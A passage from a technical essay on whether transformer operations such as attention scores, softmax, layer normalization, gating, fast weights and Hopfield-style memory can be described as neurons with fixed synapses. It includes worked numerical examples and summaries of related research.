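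A neuron with a stored weight for every pair of inputs has a much larger capacity, about $n^3/2$ bits, but it needs about $n^2/2$ weights. In all these cases, the capacity is about $n$ bits per weight. Gating therefore provides some products of signals without needing a weight for every pair.

However, an ordinary network with two hidden threshold neurons and one output neuron also reaches $2n^2$ bits, so the theorem does not show that gating makes more functions available than a small network of neurons does. Gating does reduce depth. In the Standard Model, Baldi and Vershynin need four layers, with logarithms and exponentials as activation functions, to compute a dot product that gating computes with one row of products and a sum. The theorem also concerns threshold neurons with true-or-false inputs, whereas the signals in a transformer are real-valued. For attention itself, Baldi and Vershynin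 give only an upper bound of $2mn$ bits, for $n$ positions whose queries and keys each consist of $m$ binary numbers.

### Fast weights and hypernetworks

In their 1943 paper introducing the artificial neuron, McCulloch and Pitts considered letting a network's synapses change while it runs. According to *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections*, they proposed feeding neurons' outputs back into the network as a substitute. Recurrent networks used this feedback and kept their short-term memory in the outputs of neurons.

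In *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, Schmidhuber (1992) used two feed-forward networks, one of which learns to change the weights of the other. The changes depend on the current context, so the second network's weights can vary rapidly while it processes a sequence. These are called fast weights, whereas the first network's slow weights change only during training. Schmidhuber thought fast weights might store information more efficiently, since a single weight might hold what otherwise takes a whole unit. Two layers of 100 neurons each have 200 outputs in total but up to 10,000 connections between them. In one of his two experiments, the system learned to bind a variable to a value temporarily.

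Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, used the name "hypernetwork" for a network that generates the weights of another, and credited Schmidhuber with the concept. They built two versions, only one of which departs from the Standard Model. In the static version, the hypernetwork turns a short learned vector into the weights of a layer. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated 12,544 weights from a vector of 4 numbers, and accuracy was 99.24%, against 99.28% with ordinary training. The vector does not change after training, so the generated weights are the same for every image, and the static hypernetwork is a compressed way to store ordinary synapses.

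The dynamic version computes new weights at every step of a sequence. Generating each weight separately took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues let the hypernetwork scale whole rows of a stored matrix. If $d$ is the vector of scaling factors, the recurrent network computes its next state as

$$h_t = \phi\big(d_h \odot W_h h_{t-1} + d_x \odot W_x x_t + b\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A row holds all the weights that enter one neuron from a given source, so scaling the row is the same as scaling that part of the neuron's summed input. As with the LSTM's forget gate, one can call this either gating or a change of weights.

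Whether generated weights count as synapses thus depends on when they change. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reports that hypernetworks now generate weights from task descriptions and class identities, among other things. A network generated once for a given task can keep the same weights for every input it later receives, whereas attention weights change with every text.

### Linear attention as a fast weight matrix

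The link between attention and fast weights becomes exact if one removes the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) makes this equivalence explicit. Without the softmax, and without the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the output at position $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_{u \le t} v_u \,(k_u^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{u \le t} v_u k_u^\top\Big) q_t = W_t q_t.$$

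The query $q_t$ appears in every term, so it can move outside the sum. What remains is a matrix that the model can update at each token,

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) identifies the two networks of Schmidhuber's design in these equations. The slow network consists of the stored query, key and value matrices, and it computes what to write to the fast network. The fast network is the matrix $W_t$, which the query passes through. The update adds $v_{t,a} k_{t,b}$ to the connection from input $b$ to output $a$, so a connection grows when the signals at its two ends have the same sign. This resembles Hebb's rule, an old hypothesis about learning in the brain.

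In the head with one number per position, the matrix shrinks to a single fast weight, $W_2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, this weight is 5, and multiplying it by the query, 2, gives an output of 10. The same head with softmax gave 1.881, so the equivalence holds for a different function from the one GPT-2 computes.

The derivation also shows that what counts as an input-dependent weight, unlike a stored one, depends partly on how one groups the factors. In the attention formula, the values are the signals, and a query and a key together determine how strongly each value counts. In the fast weight formula, the query is the signal, and the keys and values determine the connections. Both formulas compute the same output and differ only in the order of multiplication.

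*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues (2016) with the equivalence for attention without normalization, and Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) with turning transformer self-attention into a linear layer with fast weights.

A fast weight matrix has a fixed size, which limits what it can hold. Let the keys be (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their values (2, 3) and (5, −1). Then

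$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the query (1, 0) retrieves (2, 3) exactly. Now a third token writes the value (1, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The same query returns (2.6, 3.6), because the new key overlaps with the old one. In two dimensions there is no room for a third key at right angles to the others. One answer is the Delta Net, which *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes as a linear transformer with a different update rule. Before writing, it looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key and adds only a correction toward the new value. Researchers are still refining this rule. *Muir* (2026) studies heads with separate gates for writing and erasing.

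The entries of $W_t$ can also be stored as the outputs of recurrent neurons instead of as weights. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that does this. Gates at the input multiply the components of keys by the components of values. Linear neurons with a feedback weight of 1 add up these products over time, while neurons with a feedback weight of 0 hold the current query. Gates at the output multiply the accumulated products by the query, and a final layer adds up the results. The network reproduces linear attention exactly for vectors of any width $d$, using $d^2 + d$ recurrent neurons. However, its number of parameters grows with $d^4$, compared with $3d^2$ for the attention layer.

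Training can also find this solution. Zucchet and colleagues trained a gated network with 100 recurrent neurons to imitate a linear attention layer of width 4. They could then remove 86 neurons without changing what the network computed. The remaining 14 match the most compact version of the construction, which uses 10 neurons for the products and 4 for the query. LSTMs did not learn the construction in these experiments, although a single LSTM layer could in principle carry it out. The result supports the view that standard neurons plus gating are enough for linear attention, and it shows that the same memory can be held in either connections or neurons.

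For ordinary attention the fast weight matrix would have to be infinitely large. The derivation works because a score is a product of something computed from the key and something computed from the query. The exponential of a score can also take this form, but only as an endless sum. For keys and queries of one number each,

$$e^{kq} = 1 + kq + \frac{(kq)^2}{2} + \frac{(kq)^3}{6} + \dots,$$

and each term would need its own column in the matrix. Linear transformers replace the exponential with a function that needs only finitely many terms, and so compute something else. GPT-2 keeps the exponential and therefore has to keep the key and value of every token in its context, a store that, as Irie and Gershman point out, grows with the length of the text.

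## Softmax, normalization and position: operations on whole vectors

Softmax and normalization each turn one vector into another, and every number in the output depends on every number in the input. This can also be true of an ordinary layer of neurons, but each neuron depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum. Softmax and normalization generally don't fit that description, because one weighted sum of the inputs isn't enough to determine each output.

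### Softmax

With two scores, softmax passes this test. The attention weight on the first of two positions is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}},$$

which is the logistic function of $s_1 - s_2$. A single logistic neuron with weights 1 and −1 computes it.

With three scores, a single neuron cannot compute a softmax weight, for the same reason it cannot compute max-pooling. A neuron's output is constant along any line where its weighted sum is constant. If $s_1$ is 0, the softmax weight on the first position is $1/(1 + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3})$. This weight falls toward zero in at least one direction along every straight line in the plane of $s_2$ and $s_3$, so it is not constant along any of them.

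Baldi and Vershynin point out that a Standard Model network of depth 3 can replace softmax, with every weight set to 1 or −1, if one allows exponentials and logarithms as activation functions. Such a network follows from writing softmax as

$$\alpha_i = \exp\Big(s_i - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}\Big).$$

Neurons in the first layer compute the exponentials. A neuron in the second layer adds them up and takes the logarithm. A neuron in the third layer subtracts this logarithm from $s_i$ and takes the exponential of the difference. In the example of "The cat sat", the exponentials of the scores 0, 2 and 1 add up to 11.11, whose logarithm is 2.408. The third-layer neuron for "cat" then outputs $\exp(2 - 2.408) = 0.665$, the same attention weight as before.

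This replacement is closer to the real computation than the four squaring neurons that can imitate a multiplication. Some software does compute its intermediate value, the logarithm of the summed exponentials. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take this value from Flash Attention, a fast implementation of attention, to avoid extracting the attention weights.

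When softmax is written without logarithms, the division is the only step that doesn't fit a description in terms of neurons and synapses, because it multiplies one computed number, $e^{s_i}$, by another, the reciprocal of the sum. The other steps fit, since each exponential is a function of one number and a linear neuron can add the exponentials.

Some designs leave out softmax's division. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) lists several, including sigmoid attention, which applies a logistic function to each score separately, and ReLU attention, which applies a ReLU. In these designs, the attention weights don't have to add up to 1, and each weight depends on a single score. The scores are still products of queries and keys.

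### Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Layer normalization also ends in a division. With the stored scale set to 1 and the offset to 0, it treats the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 9) as follows:

| Vector | Mean | After subtracting the mean | Standard deviation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0.816 | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) |
| (1, 2, 9) | 4 | (−3, −2, 5) | 3.559 | (−0.84, −0.56, 1.40) |

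The first input is 1 in both vectors, but the first output rises from −1.22 to −0.84. Subtracting the mean cannot explain the rise, because it lowers the first entry from −1 to −3. This subtraction also fits the neuron description, since

$$x_1 - \mu = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}x_3$$

is a weighted sum with fixed weights. The output rises because the standard deviation, by which the model divides, has more than quadrupled.

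No single neuron can carry out all of layer normalization. Multiplying every entry of a vector by a positive number multiplies its standard deviation by the same number, so (2, 4, 6) gives the same output as (1, 2, 3), apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. If a neuron computed the first output, scaling the inputs would move its weighted sum, before the bias, through every number of the same sign without changing the output. The neuron could therefore produce at most three different outputs, one for positive sums, one for negative sums and one for zero. But the first output of layer normalization takes more than three values, including −1.22 for (1, 2, 3), −0.84 for (1, 2, 9), 0 for (2, 1, 3) and 1.22 for (3, 2, 1).

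RMSNorm, which many recent language models use instead, leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$\hat{x}_i = \gamma_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

RMSNorm divides (1, 2, 3) by 2.16, giving a first output of 0.46, and divides (1, 2, 9) by 5.35, giving a first output of 0.19. Layer normalization is the same as subtracting the mean and then applying RMSNorm. A layer of neurons could do the subtraction, which RMSNorm omits, but not the rescaling that RMSNorm keeps.

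Baldi and Vershynin also give a Standard Model network for normalizing a vector. Building one from logarithms is more awkward than it is for softmax, because a logarithm needs a positive input and the entries of a stream vector can be negative, so the network has to handle their signs separately.

Still, the only part of normalization that doesn't fit the neuron description is the divisor, a single number per position that all entries of the vector share (512 in the base model of 2017). If a researcher froze the divisors at their values for one text, normalization would become a layer of linear neurons, just as attention does with frozen attention weights. The stored scale and offset already fit the description, since they are a weight and a bias for each entry.

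### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that is useful only occasionally needs some way to add nothing to the residual stream. Trained models approximate this by giving most of the attention weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is usually the first token of the text, which every position can attend to under the causal mask.

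Suppose the first of ten tokens has a value vector of zero and a score of 5, and the other nine have scores of 0. The first token's attention weight is $e^5/(e^5 + 9)$, or 0.943. The head's output is then about 6% of the plain average of the other nine value vectors. In several models with ordinary attention, Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was much shorter than those of later tokens. Setting it to zero made little difference to performance.

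Ran-Milo describes two heads from earlier studies that seem to use a sink in this way. The one in Google's Gemma 7B becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the marker that begins every text. The one in Meta's Llama 2-7B spreads its attention over many tokens in computer code, but attends almost entirely to the first position in Wikipedia text.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that sinks are unavoidable for one simple task, so they are not always just a by-product of training. In this task, each sequence starts with a marker and contains one trigger token. The network must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the marker, at the trigger and zero at every other position. For a single softmax attention layer, the weight on the marker at every non-trigger position must approach 1 as the worst-case error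 approaches 0.

The proof relies on two conflicting requirements for the value vectors. If the layer gave substantial weight to an ordinary token where the output should be zero, the value matrix would have to map that token close to zero. But computing the average at the trigger requires the same token's value. Only the marker, which carries no content, can receive the weight without interfering with the average. ReLU attention solves the task exactly with no weight on the marker where the output should be zero. In networks that Ran-Milo trained on the task, softmax attention developed strong sinks and ReLU attention did not.

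For networks with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. It also covers only networks made entirely of attention layers. A full transformer has feed-forward layers, which might learn to cancel an unwanted output, so the theorem does not show that language models must have sinks.

### Sink terms and gates

Designers can give a head a more direct way to output almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a sink term to the softmax, which acts like an extra token with a learned score $b$ and no value vector:

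$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z + e^b}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, instead multiplies each head's output by a gate computed from the current token. The two designs are closely related. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, prove that softmax with a sink term equals ordinary softmax times a logistic (or sigmoid) gate:

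$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = \alpha_i \, \sigma(\log Z - b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For the scores 0, 2 and 1 and a sink term with $b = 3$, the gate is $\sigma(2.408 - 3) = 0.356$. The attention weights shrink from 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.032, 0.237 and 0.087, which add up to 0.356.

The gate is a logistic neuron with a bias of $-b$. Its input is the same logarithm that appears in the middle of the depth-3 network. Only the multiplication by the gate's output does not fit the description of a neuron.

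Fu and colleagues extend the identity to ordinary attention sinks. If the first token's value is zero, the head's output equals an average of the other tokens' values, multiplied by 1 minus the first token's attention weight. This factor acts as an implicit gate, and in the example with ten tokens it is 0.057. So a model can learn to gate its heads even if its architecture has no explicit gate.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding explicit gates. Their main comparison used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. The models had 15 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the average share of attention that went to the first token and the perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

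| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for each number in a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head's output | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the outputs, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the outputs, the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the outputs, always between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

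The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the token that supplied the query, and the gate could close almost completely. The improvement in perplexity was not due to extra parameters alone, since one gate per head added 1.6 million parameters, while adding 400 million parameters as extra experts lowered perplexity only to 5.964.

Removing the sink does not explain most of the improvement either. The gate shared by all heads left 30.1% of the attention on the first token but achieved most of the gain in perplexity. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, without a gate, also lowered the perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the added nonlinearity. Without it, the value and output matrices amount to a single linear map, and putting a gate or a normalization between them makes the layer more expressive.

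The gates made more difference on long texts. Models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and then adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens scored 79.8 on a long-context test with gates and 79.5 without. After a further extension to 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* separates a head's ability to output nothing from the other effects of a gate. It compares models of 10 million to 350 million parameters that differ only in their attention mechanism, with three runs of each variant. A sink term alone reduced the prediction loss by 0.0185 nats in the smallest models and 0.0052 nats in models of 124 million parameters. At 350 million parameters the reduction averaged 0.0103 nats, but the three runs gave 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026, so the benefit at that size is uncertain. Adding a gate on the value vectors, which can weaken a value according to its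 content, reduced the loss at that size by a further 0.0084 or 0.0089 nats, depending on the type of gate.

Although these gains were small, the sink term took 12% of the attention in the smallest models and 54% in the largest. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it took between 34% and 48%. In the 350-million-parameter model without a sink term, the first token received only 11% of the attention, but 46% went to tokens whose value vectors were among the shortest quarter for their head, compared with 13% in the model with a sink term. This suggests that ordinary heads also reduce their output by attending to many tokens with short value vectors, and that the share of attention on the first token understates how often they do so.

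The shared divisor also dilutes attention as the context grows, and a sink term does not solve this problem. A token with a score of 5 receives 60% of the attention among 100 other tokens with scores of 0, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Gollapudi and colleagues saw this effect in a model with 0.6 billion parameters that they trained to find the document that answers a query. As they increased the documents in its context from 500 to 10,000, the right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output vector's length shrank by only 36%, so the layer still wrote a large vector to the stream, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

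With 10,000 documents, adding a sink term raised the rate of correct answers on one set of queries from 0.2% to only 2.5%. The identity explains why the gain was so small. The gate multiplies all of a head's attention weights by the same factor, so it cannot change the right document's share. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents does change the shares, and it raised the rate to more than 16%.

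### Lookups, additions and positions

The remaining operations fit the neuron description. The embedding step looks up a stored vector, which seems to involve no neurons. But one can represent a token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of three tokens, the second is (0, 1, 0), and

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -1 & 0.5 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

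picks out the second column. The lookup is therefore a shortcut for a layer of linear neurons in which only one input is on.

Concatenating the heads' results involves no arithmetic and only sets where each number goes. In a residual addition, each entry of the new vector is a linear neuron with two incoming connections of weight 1.

Learned position vectors work like token embeddings, with a one-hot vector for the position. The sine and cosine waves of the 2017 model can be treated the same way, since they also give each position a fixed vector. The causal mask also depends only on position, and amounts to leaving out connections from later tokens.

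Rotary position encoding, common in recent models, adds nothing to the token vectors. It takes the components of each query and key in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. For a query at position $t$, with an angle of $\theta$ per step, this gives

$$q_1' = q_1 \cos t\theta - q_2 \sin t\theta, \qquad q_2' = q_1 \sin t\theta + q_2 \cos t\theta.$$

Both are weighted sums whose weights depend on the position but not on the text. If the copies of a unit at different positions count as separate neurons, each copy has fixed weights, so rotary encoding fits the neuron description, although the copies no longer share the same weights.

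The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the distance between their positions, but not on where the pair appears in the text. If $\theta$ is 90 degrees and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, their dot product is 1 at the same position, 0 one step apart and −1 two steps apart. The weight between two neurons in a convolutional layer also depends on the distance between them, but not on where the pair is.

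Baldi and Vershynin contrast recurrent networks, whose wiring reflects the order of the words, with transformers that add position information to their inputs. Rotary encoding puts position back into the wiring. The position numbers are a design choice. Gollapudi and colleagues, for example, restart them at the beginning of every document, so a document's tokens go through the same rotations wherever the document appears in the context.

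The table shows whether each operation meets the two conditions of the strict definition, fixed weights and one weighted sum. The last row refers to a newer type of feed-forward layer that multiplies the outputs of two sets of units.

| Operation | Inside the neuron description? | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding and added position vectors | Inside | None |
| Rotary position encoding | Inside, with different weights at each position | None |
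| Query, key, value and output matrices | Inside | None |
| Attention scores | Outside | Fixed weight: multiplies queries by keys |
| Causal mask | Inside, as missing connections | None |
| Softmax over three or more scores | Outside | One weighted sum: divides by a total over all scores |
| Weighted sum of values | Outside | Fixed weight: multiplies values by attention weights |
| Sink term or gate on a head's output | Outside | Fixed weight: multiplies the output by a computed number |
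| Concatenation and residual addition | Inside | None |
| Subtracting the mean; stored scale and offset | Inside | None |
| Division in layer normalization and RMSNorm | Outside | One weighted sum: divides by a number computed from all entries |
| Feed-forward layer with ReLU or GELU | Inside | None |
| Gated feed-forward layer | Outside | Fixed weight: multiplies two computed signals |

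## Rebuilding attention from neuron-like parts

Four squaring neurons can imitate a multiplication in a transformer, but GPT-2 contains no such neurons. A stronger way to defend the neuron description is to add other kinds of parts until it covers the steps GPT-2 does carry out. Several groups have done this, some by adding a new kind of connection or cell and one by changing the transformer itself.

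### Connections with a second input

Giunti and Garavaglia work out the fullest version in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, starting from three types of simple network. A dense linear network connects every input unit to every output unit, and each output unit adds up its weighted inputs. A one-to-one additive network connects each input unit to a single output unit, which adds a number to the signal. A one-to-one multiplicative network has the same connections but multiplies the signal instead. With stored numbers, these networks cover the matrix products, biases and normalization scales. Giunti and Garavaglia also introduce the "output-weight interconnection", a link through which the output of one network becomes a connection weight in another.

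For example, suppose the numbers in the head with one number per position are 1 and 2, so the query at position 2 is 2. The query enters a linear network with one output unit for each position. Its weights are the two keys, 1 and 2, so it outputs the scores 2 and 4. Softmax turns the scores into 0.119 and 0.881, which enter a second linear network. The weights of this second network are the two values, 1 and 2, so it outputs 0.119 × 1 + 0.881 × 2 = 1.881, the same result as before.

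In this account, the attention weights are signals, and the keys and values are connection weights. In the second step, where the attention weights multiply the values, the usual reading is that the values are the signals and the attention weights are the connection weights. Both readings describe the same product, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

Giunti and Garavaglia explain how a connection can receive its weight from elsewhere by moving the multiplication out of the neuron and into the connection. Each connection contains a small multiplying unit with two inputs, one for the signal and one for the number that multiplies it. If the signal is 2 and the second input is 0.5, the connection delivers 1. The neuron at the far end only has to add. An ordinary synapse is the special case in which the second input never changes. Baldi and Vershynin's term for this mechanism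 is synaptic gating.

For a biological counterpart, they point to the axo-axonic synapse, where one neuron's axon ends on another's and changes how much neurotransmitter the second neuron releases. They add that the biological mechanism need not be ordinary multiplication. That makes the comparison easier to accept but weaker, since a circuit that combines signals differently may compute a different function from GPT-2's.

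They claim that groups of simple networks, joined by these links, can represent everything a trained transformer does when it processes a text. They argue that each module carries out the same mathematical operations as its counterpart, so the complete systems do too. This is a stronger result than universal approximation, because the reconstruction has counterparts for the real model's keys, scores and values.

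However, softmax, normalization and ReLU enter the reconstruction as ready-made blocks. In each block, unweighted links connect a row of input units to a row of functional units, which compute whatever the operation requires. The equivalence therefore holds for softmax because softmax is itself on the list of parts. The list also treats ReLU and softmax as the same general kind of part, although ReLU acts on one number at a time and softmax acts on all the scores together. Under the strict definition, this difference means that a neuron can include ReLU but not softmax. The reconstruction gives a clear account of an enlarged synapse but no comparable account of an enlarged neuron.

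### Counting the weights that a prompt creates

*The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* also counts how many input-dependent weights a text produces. For a model with $N$ layers, $h$ heads per layer, keys of $d_k$ numbers, values of $d_v$ numbers and a residual stream $d$ numbers wide, a text of $n$ tokens produces

$$D(n) = N\,\big[\,h(d_k + d_v) + 2d\,\big]\,n.$$

GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, keys and values of 128 numbers, and a stream 12,288 numbers wide. The first term in the brackets is 96 × 256 = 24,576, and the second is 2 × 12,288 = 24,576. Multiplying their sum by 96 layers gives 4,718,592 input-dependent weights per token. At GPT-3's maximum length of 2,048 tokens, this comes to about 9.66 billion, which is 5.5% as many as the model's 174.6 billion trained parameters.

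The first term counts keys and values. The second counts residual additions, so half the total depends on treating those additions as connections whose weights vary with the input. The reconstruction uses the output of an attention or feed-forward layer as the "weights" of a one-to-one additive network, which adds them to the residual stream.

Treating one input of a residual addition as a weight is hard to defend. In the sum 5 + 2, either number could be the signal and the other the weight. By the same rule, a linear neuron that adds two inputs has an input-dependent weight, because its second input can be called a weight added to the first. Every network of ordinary neurons would then have such weights, and the count could no longer distinguish a transformer from a network with fixed synapses. Under the strict definition, a residual addition needs only two connections with a weight of 1.

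Without the residual additions, the count falls to 2,359,296 per token. At 2,048 tokens, that is about 4.83 billion, equal to 2.8% of the number of trained parameters. This count covers only the keys and values that a model of this kind keeps in memory for each token in its context.

Even this smaller count depends on which factor counts as the weight. If the attention weights are treated as weights and the values as signals, a head has one weight for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. A text of 2,048 tokens has 2,098,176 such pairs, so GPT-3's 9,216 heads would have about 19.3 billion attention weights if every head attended to the whole text. The actual number is smaller because GPT-3 restricts some of its attention to nearby tokens. The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the text's length, whereas the number of keys and values grows in proportion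 to the length.

The 5.5% figure also does not measure importance, as *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* warns. A generated weight may have a large effect on the output or none.

Giunti and Garavaglia call the dependence of a transformer's weights on its input "strong prompt sensitivity". They illustrate it with a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. They report that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 72.8% of 254 tests when it had a 187-word prompt describing a personality and writing style, and in 35.5% of 141 tests when it had a 21-word prompt that only told it to pass as human. They do not present these results as a test of their theory, and the results could not serve as one, because a network with only fixed weights can also respond very differently to two prompts.

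### Memory units

If keys and values are connection weights, an attention head is a network with one hidden layer that has a unit for each token. Research on associative memory also led to this kind of network. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections among its neurons. Given an incomplete or noisy pattern, it moves step by step toward a stored one.

Modern Hopfield networks can store many more patterns than classical ones, but their early versions required interactions among more than two neurons, which ordinary synapses cannot provide. In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, Krotov and Hopfield (2020) added hidden memory units so that each connection joins only two units. The weights between a memory unit and the other neurons store one pattern.

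Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that one step of such a network has the form of attention. If the columns of a matrix $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the network's current state, the next state is

$$\xi' = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi).$$

The product $X^\top \xi$ compares the state with every pattern, and the number $\beta$ sets how strongly the next state is weighted toward the best match. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (0.9, 0.2). With $\beta = 8$, the next state is about (0.996, 0.004), which is almost exactly the first pattern. With $\beta = 1$, it is about (0.67, 0.33), a blend of the two. In attention, the query is the state and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. Attention also has separate keys and values, whereas the simple Hopfield network uses the same patterns for both matching and output.

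This account usefully describes a head as retrieving stored content by similarity, but it satisfies the strict definition no better than the usual description does. The memory units share a softmax, so each unit's output depends on the inputs to all of them. Each new token in a transformer also adds a memory unit whose weights the model has just computed from the text, whereas a trained Hopfield network can keep its connections fixed during retrieval.

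*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses the result of Ramsauer and colleagues to compare attention with the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The paper compares the two by function, so the comparison depends on whether attention plays a similar causal role in a larger system, not on whether attention heads resemble hippocampal neurons. The comparison can therefore succeed without identifying any neurons inside a transformer.

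### Recurrent neurons and astrocytes

The gated recurrent network of Zucchet and colleagues keeps its weights fixed, but it is much larger than an attention layer. For vectors of 64 numbers, their basic construction needs 4,160 recurrent neurons and on the order of 64⁴ (16.8 million) parameters, compared with 12,288 parameters for the attention layer. They describe this as squaring attention's parameter count.

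Many of these parameters are redundant. Placing the output gate differently reduces the growth to the third power, and attention layers whose matrices have low rank (few independent directions in their output) need fewer neurons. Whether attention in real language models can be compressed this way is an open question. In training, the network reliably found the solution only when it had about twice as many neurons as the construction requires.

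Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the multiplication itself matters. When they replaced the gates with a hidden layer of ordinary neurons and the same number of parameters, the network imitated attention much less well. By the universal approximation theorem, enough ordinary neurons could have imitated it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution at a practical size. They also argue that the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular relative of the LSTM, cannot implement linear attention because it has no way to multiply keys by values.

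Good performance on a task is a poor guide to whether a network contains attention. Zucchet and colleagues gave networks several pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and asked for the output for a new input. Their simplified gated network learned the same method as linear attention, one step of gradient descent, which corrects an initial guess once in the direction that most reduces the error. Its error was 0.0945, against 0.0947 for the best possible single step. But the GRU, which was the furthest from attention, did better than the other networks with nonlinear gates, evidently by using a different method.

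The recurrent construction leaves out the division in softmax. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building Transformers from Neurons and Astrocytes*, assign this division to another type of cell. Astrocytes are non-neuronal brain cells with fine branches that wrap around synapses, and a single astrocyte can touch a great many of them. The proposal starts from linear attention with a divisor,

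$$y = \frac{\sum_u v_u\, \phi(k_u)^\top \phi(q)}{\sum_u \phi(k_u)^\top \phi(q)},$$

where the function $\phi$ stands for a layer of hidden neurons that turns a key or query into a longer vector. The numerator is a fast weight matrix applied to the query, and synapses can build it up by Hebbian learning. The denominator is one number that all the synapses share. The astrocyte sums the activity near its synapses to obtain this number, then scales the synapses down accordingly. If two tokens match the query with strengths 1 and 4 and have values 10 and 20, the synapses alone would deliver 90. The astrocyte's sum is 5, and dividing by it gives 18, a proper weighted average.

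The proposal only approximates softmax with a finite number of hidden neurons, because an exact exponential would need infinitely many. It also adds astrocytes, which are neither neurons nor synapses, to compute the divisor. Experiments would have to show whether astrocytes in the brain do this, but the result would not change the description of GPT-2, where a program calculates the divisor.

### Working memory in synapses

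*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model designed from the start out of neuron-like parts. The model, from the company Pathway, has $n$ neurons and two sets of connections. The first set stays fixed after training. The second set, $\sigma$, changes while the model processes a text and serves as its working memory.

This memory follows two rules. First, an active neuron $i$ passes its signal to neuron $j$ in proportion to the connection strength $\sigma(i,j)$. Second, when activity in $i$ precedes activity in $j$, $\sigma(i,j)$ grows by the product of the two activities. Suppose $\sigma(i,j)$ starts at 0, and $i$ becomes active at level 1, followed by $j$ at level 0.5. The connection strength grows to 0.5. If $i$ later becomes active at level 1 again, it adds 0.5 to the input of $j$.

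Both rules are special cases of one equation. If $z_1, z_2, \dots$ are the changing quantities in the system, whether neuron activities or connection strengths, each step changes $z_c$ by

$$\Delta z_c = \sum_{a,b} \rho_{abc}\, z_a z_b - \delta_c\, z_c.$$

Each quantity fades at a fixed rate $\delta_c$ and grows with the products of pairs of quantities, at fixed rates $\rho_{abc}$. The sum of these products is the total input of a sigma-pi unit, so the added part is again the multiplication of two signals. Kosowski and colleagues restrict the equation so that the three quantities related by each rate $\rho_{abc}$ always belong to two neurons and the connection between them, which means no neuron depends on information from a distant part of the network.

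Spiking neurons can do this multiplication simply. If two neurons fire independently with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, they fire together with a probability of 0.2. A mechanism that responds only when both fire therefore outputs, on average, the product of the two signals.

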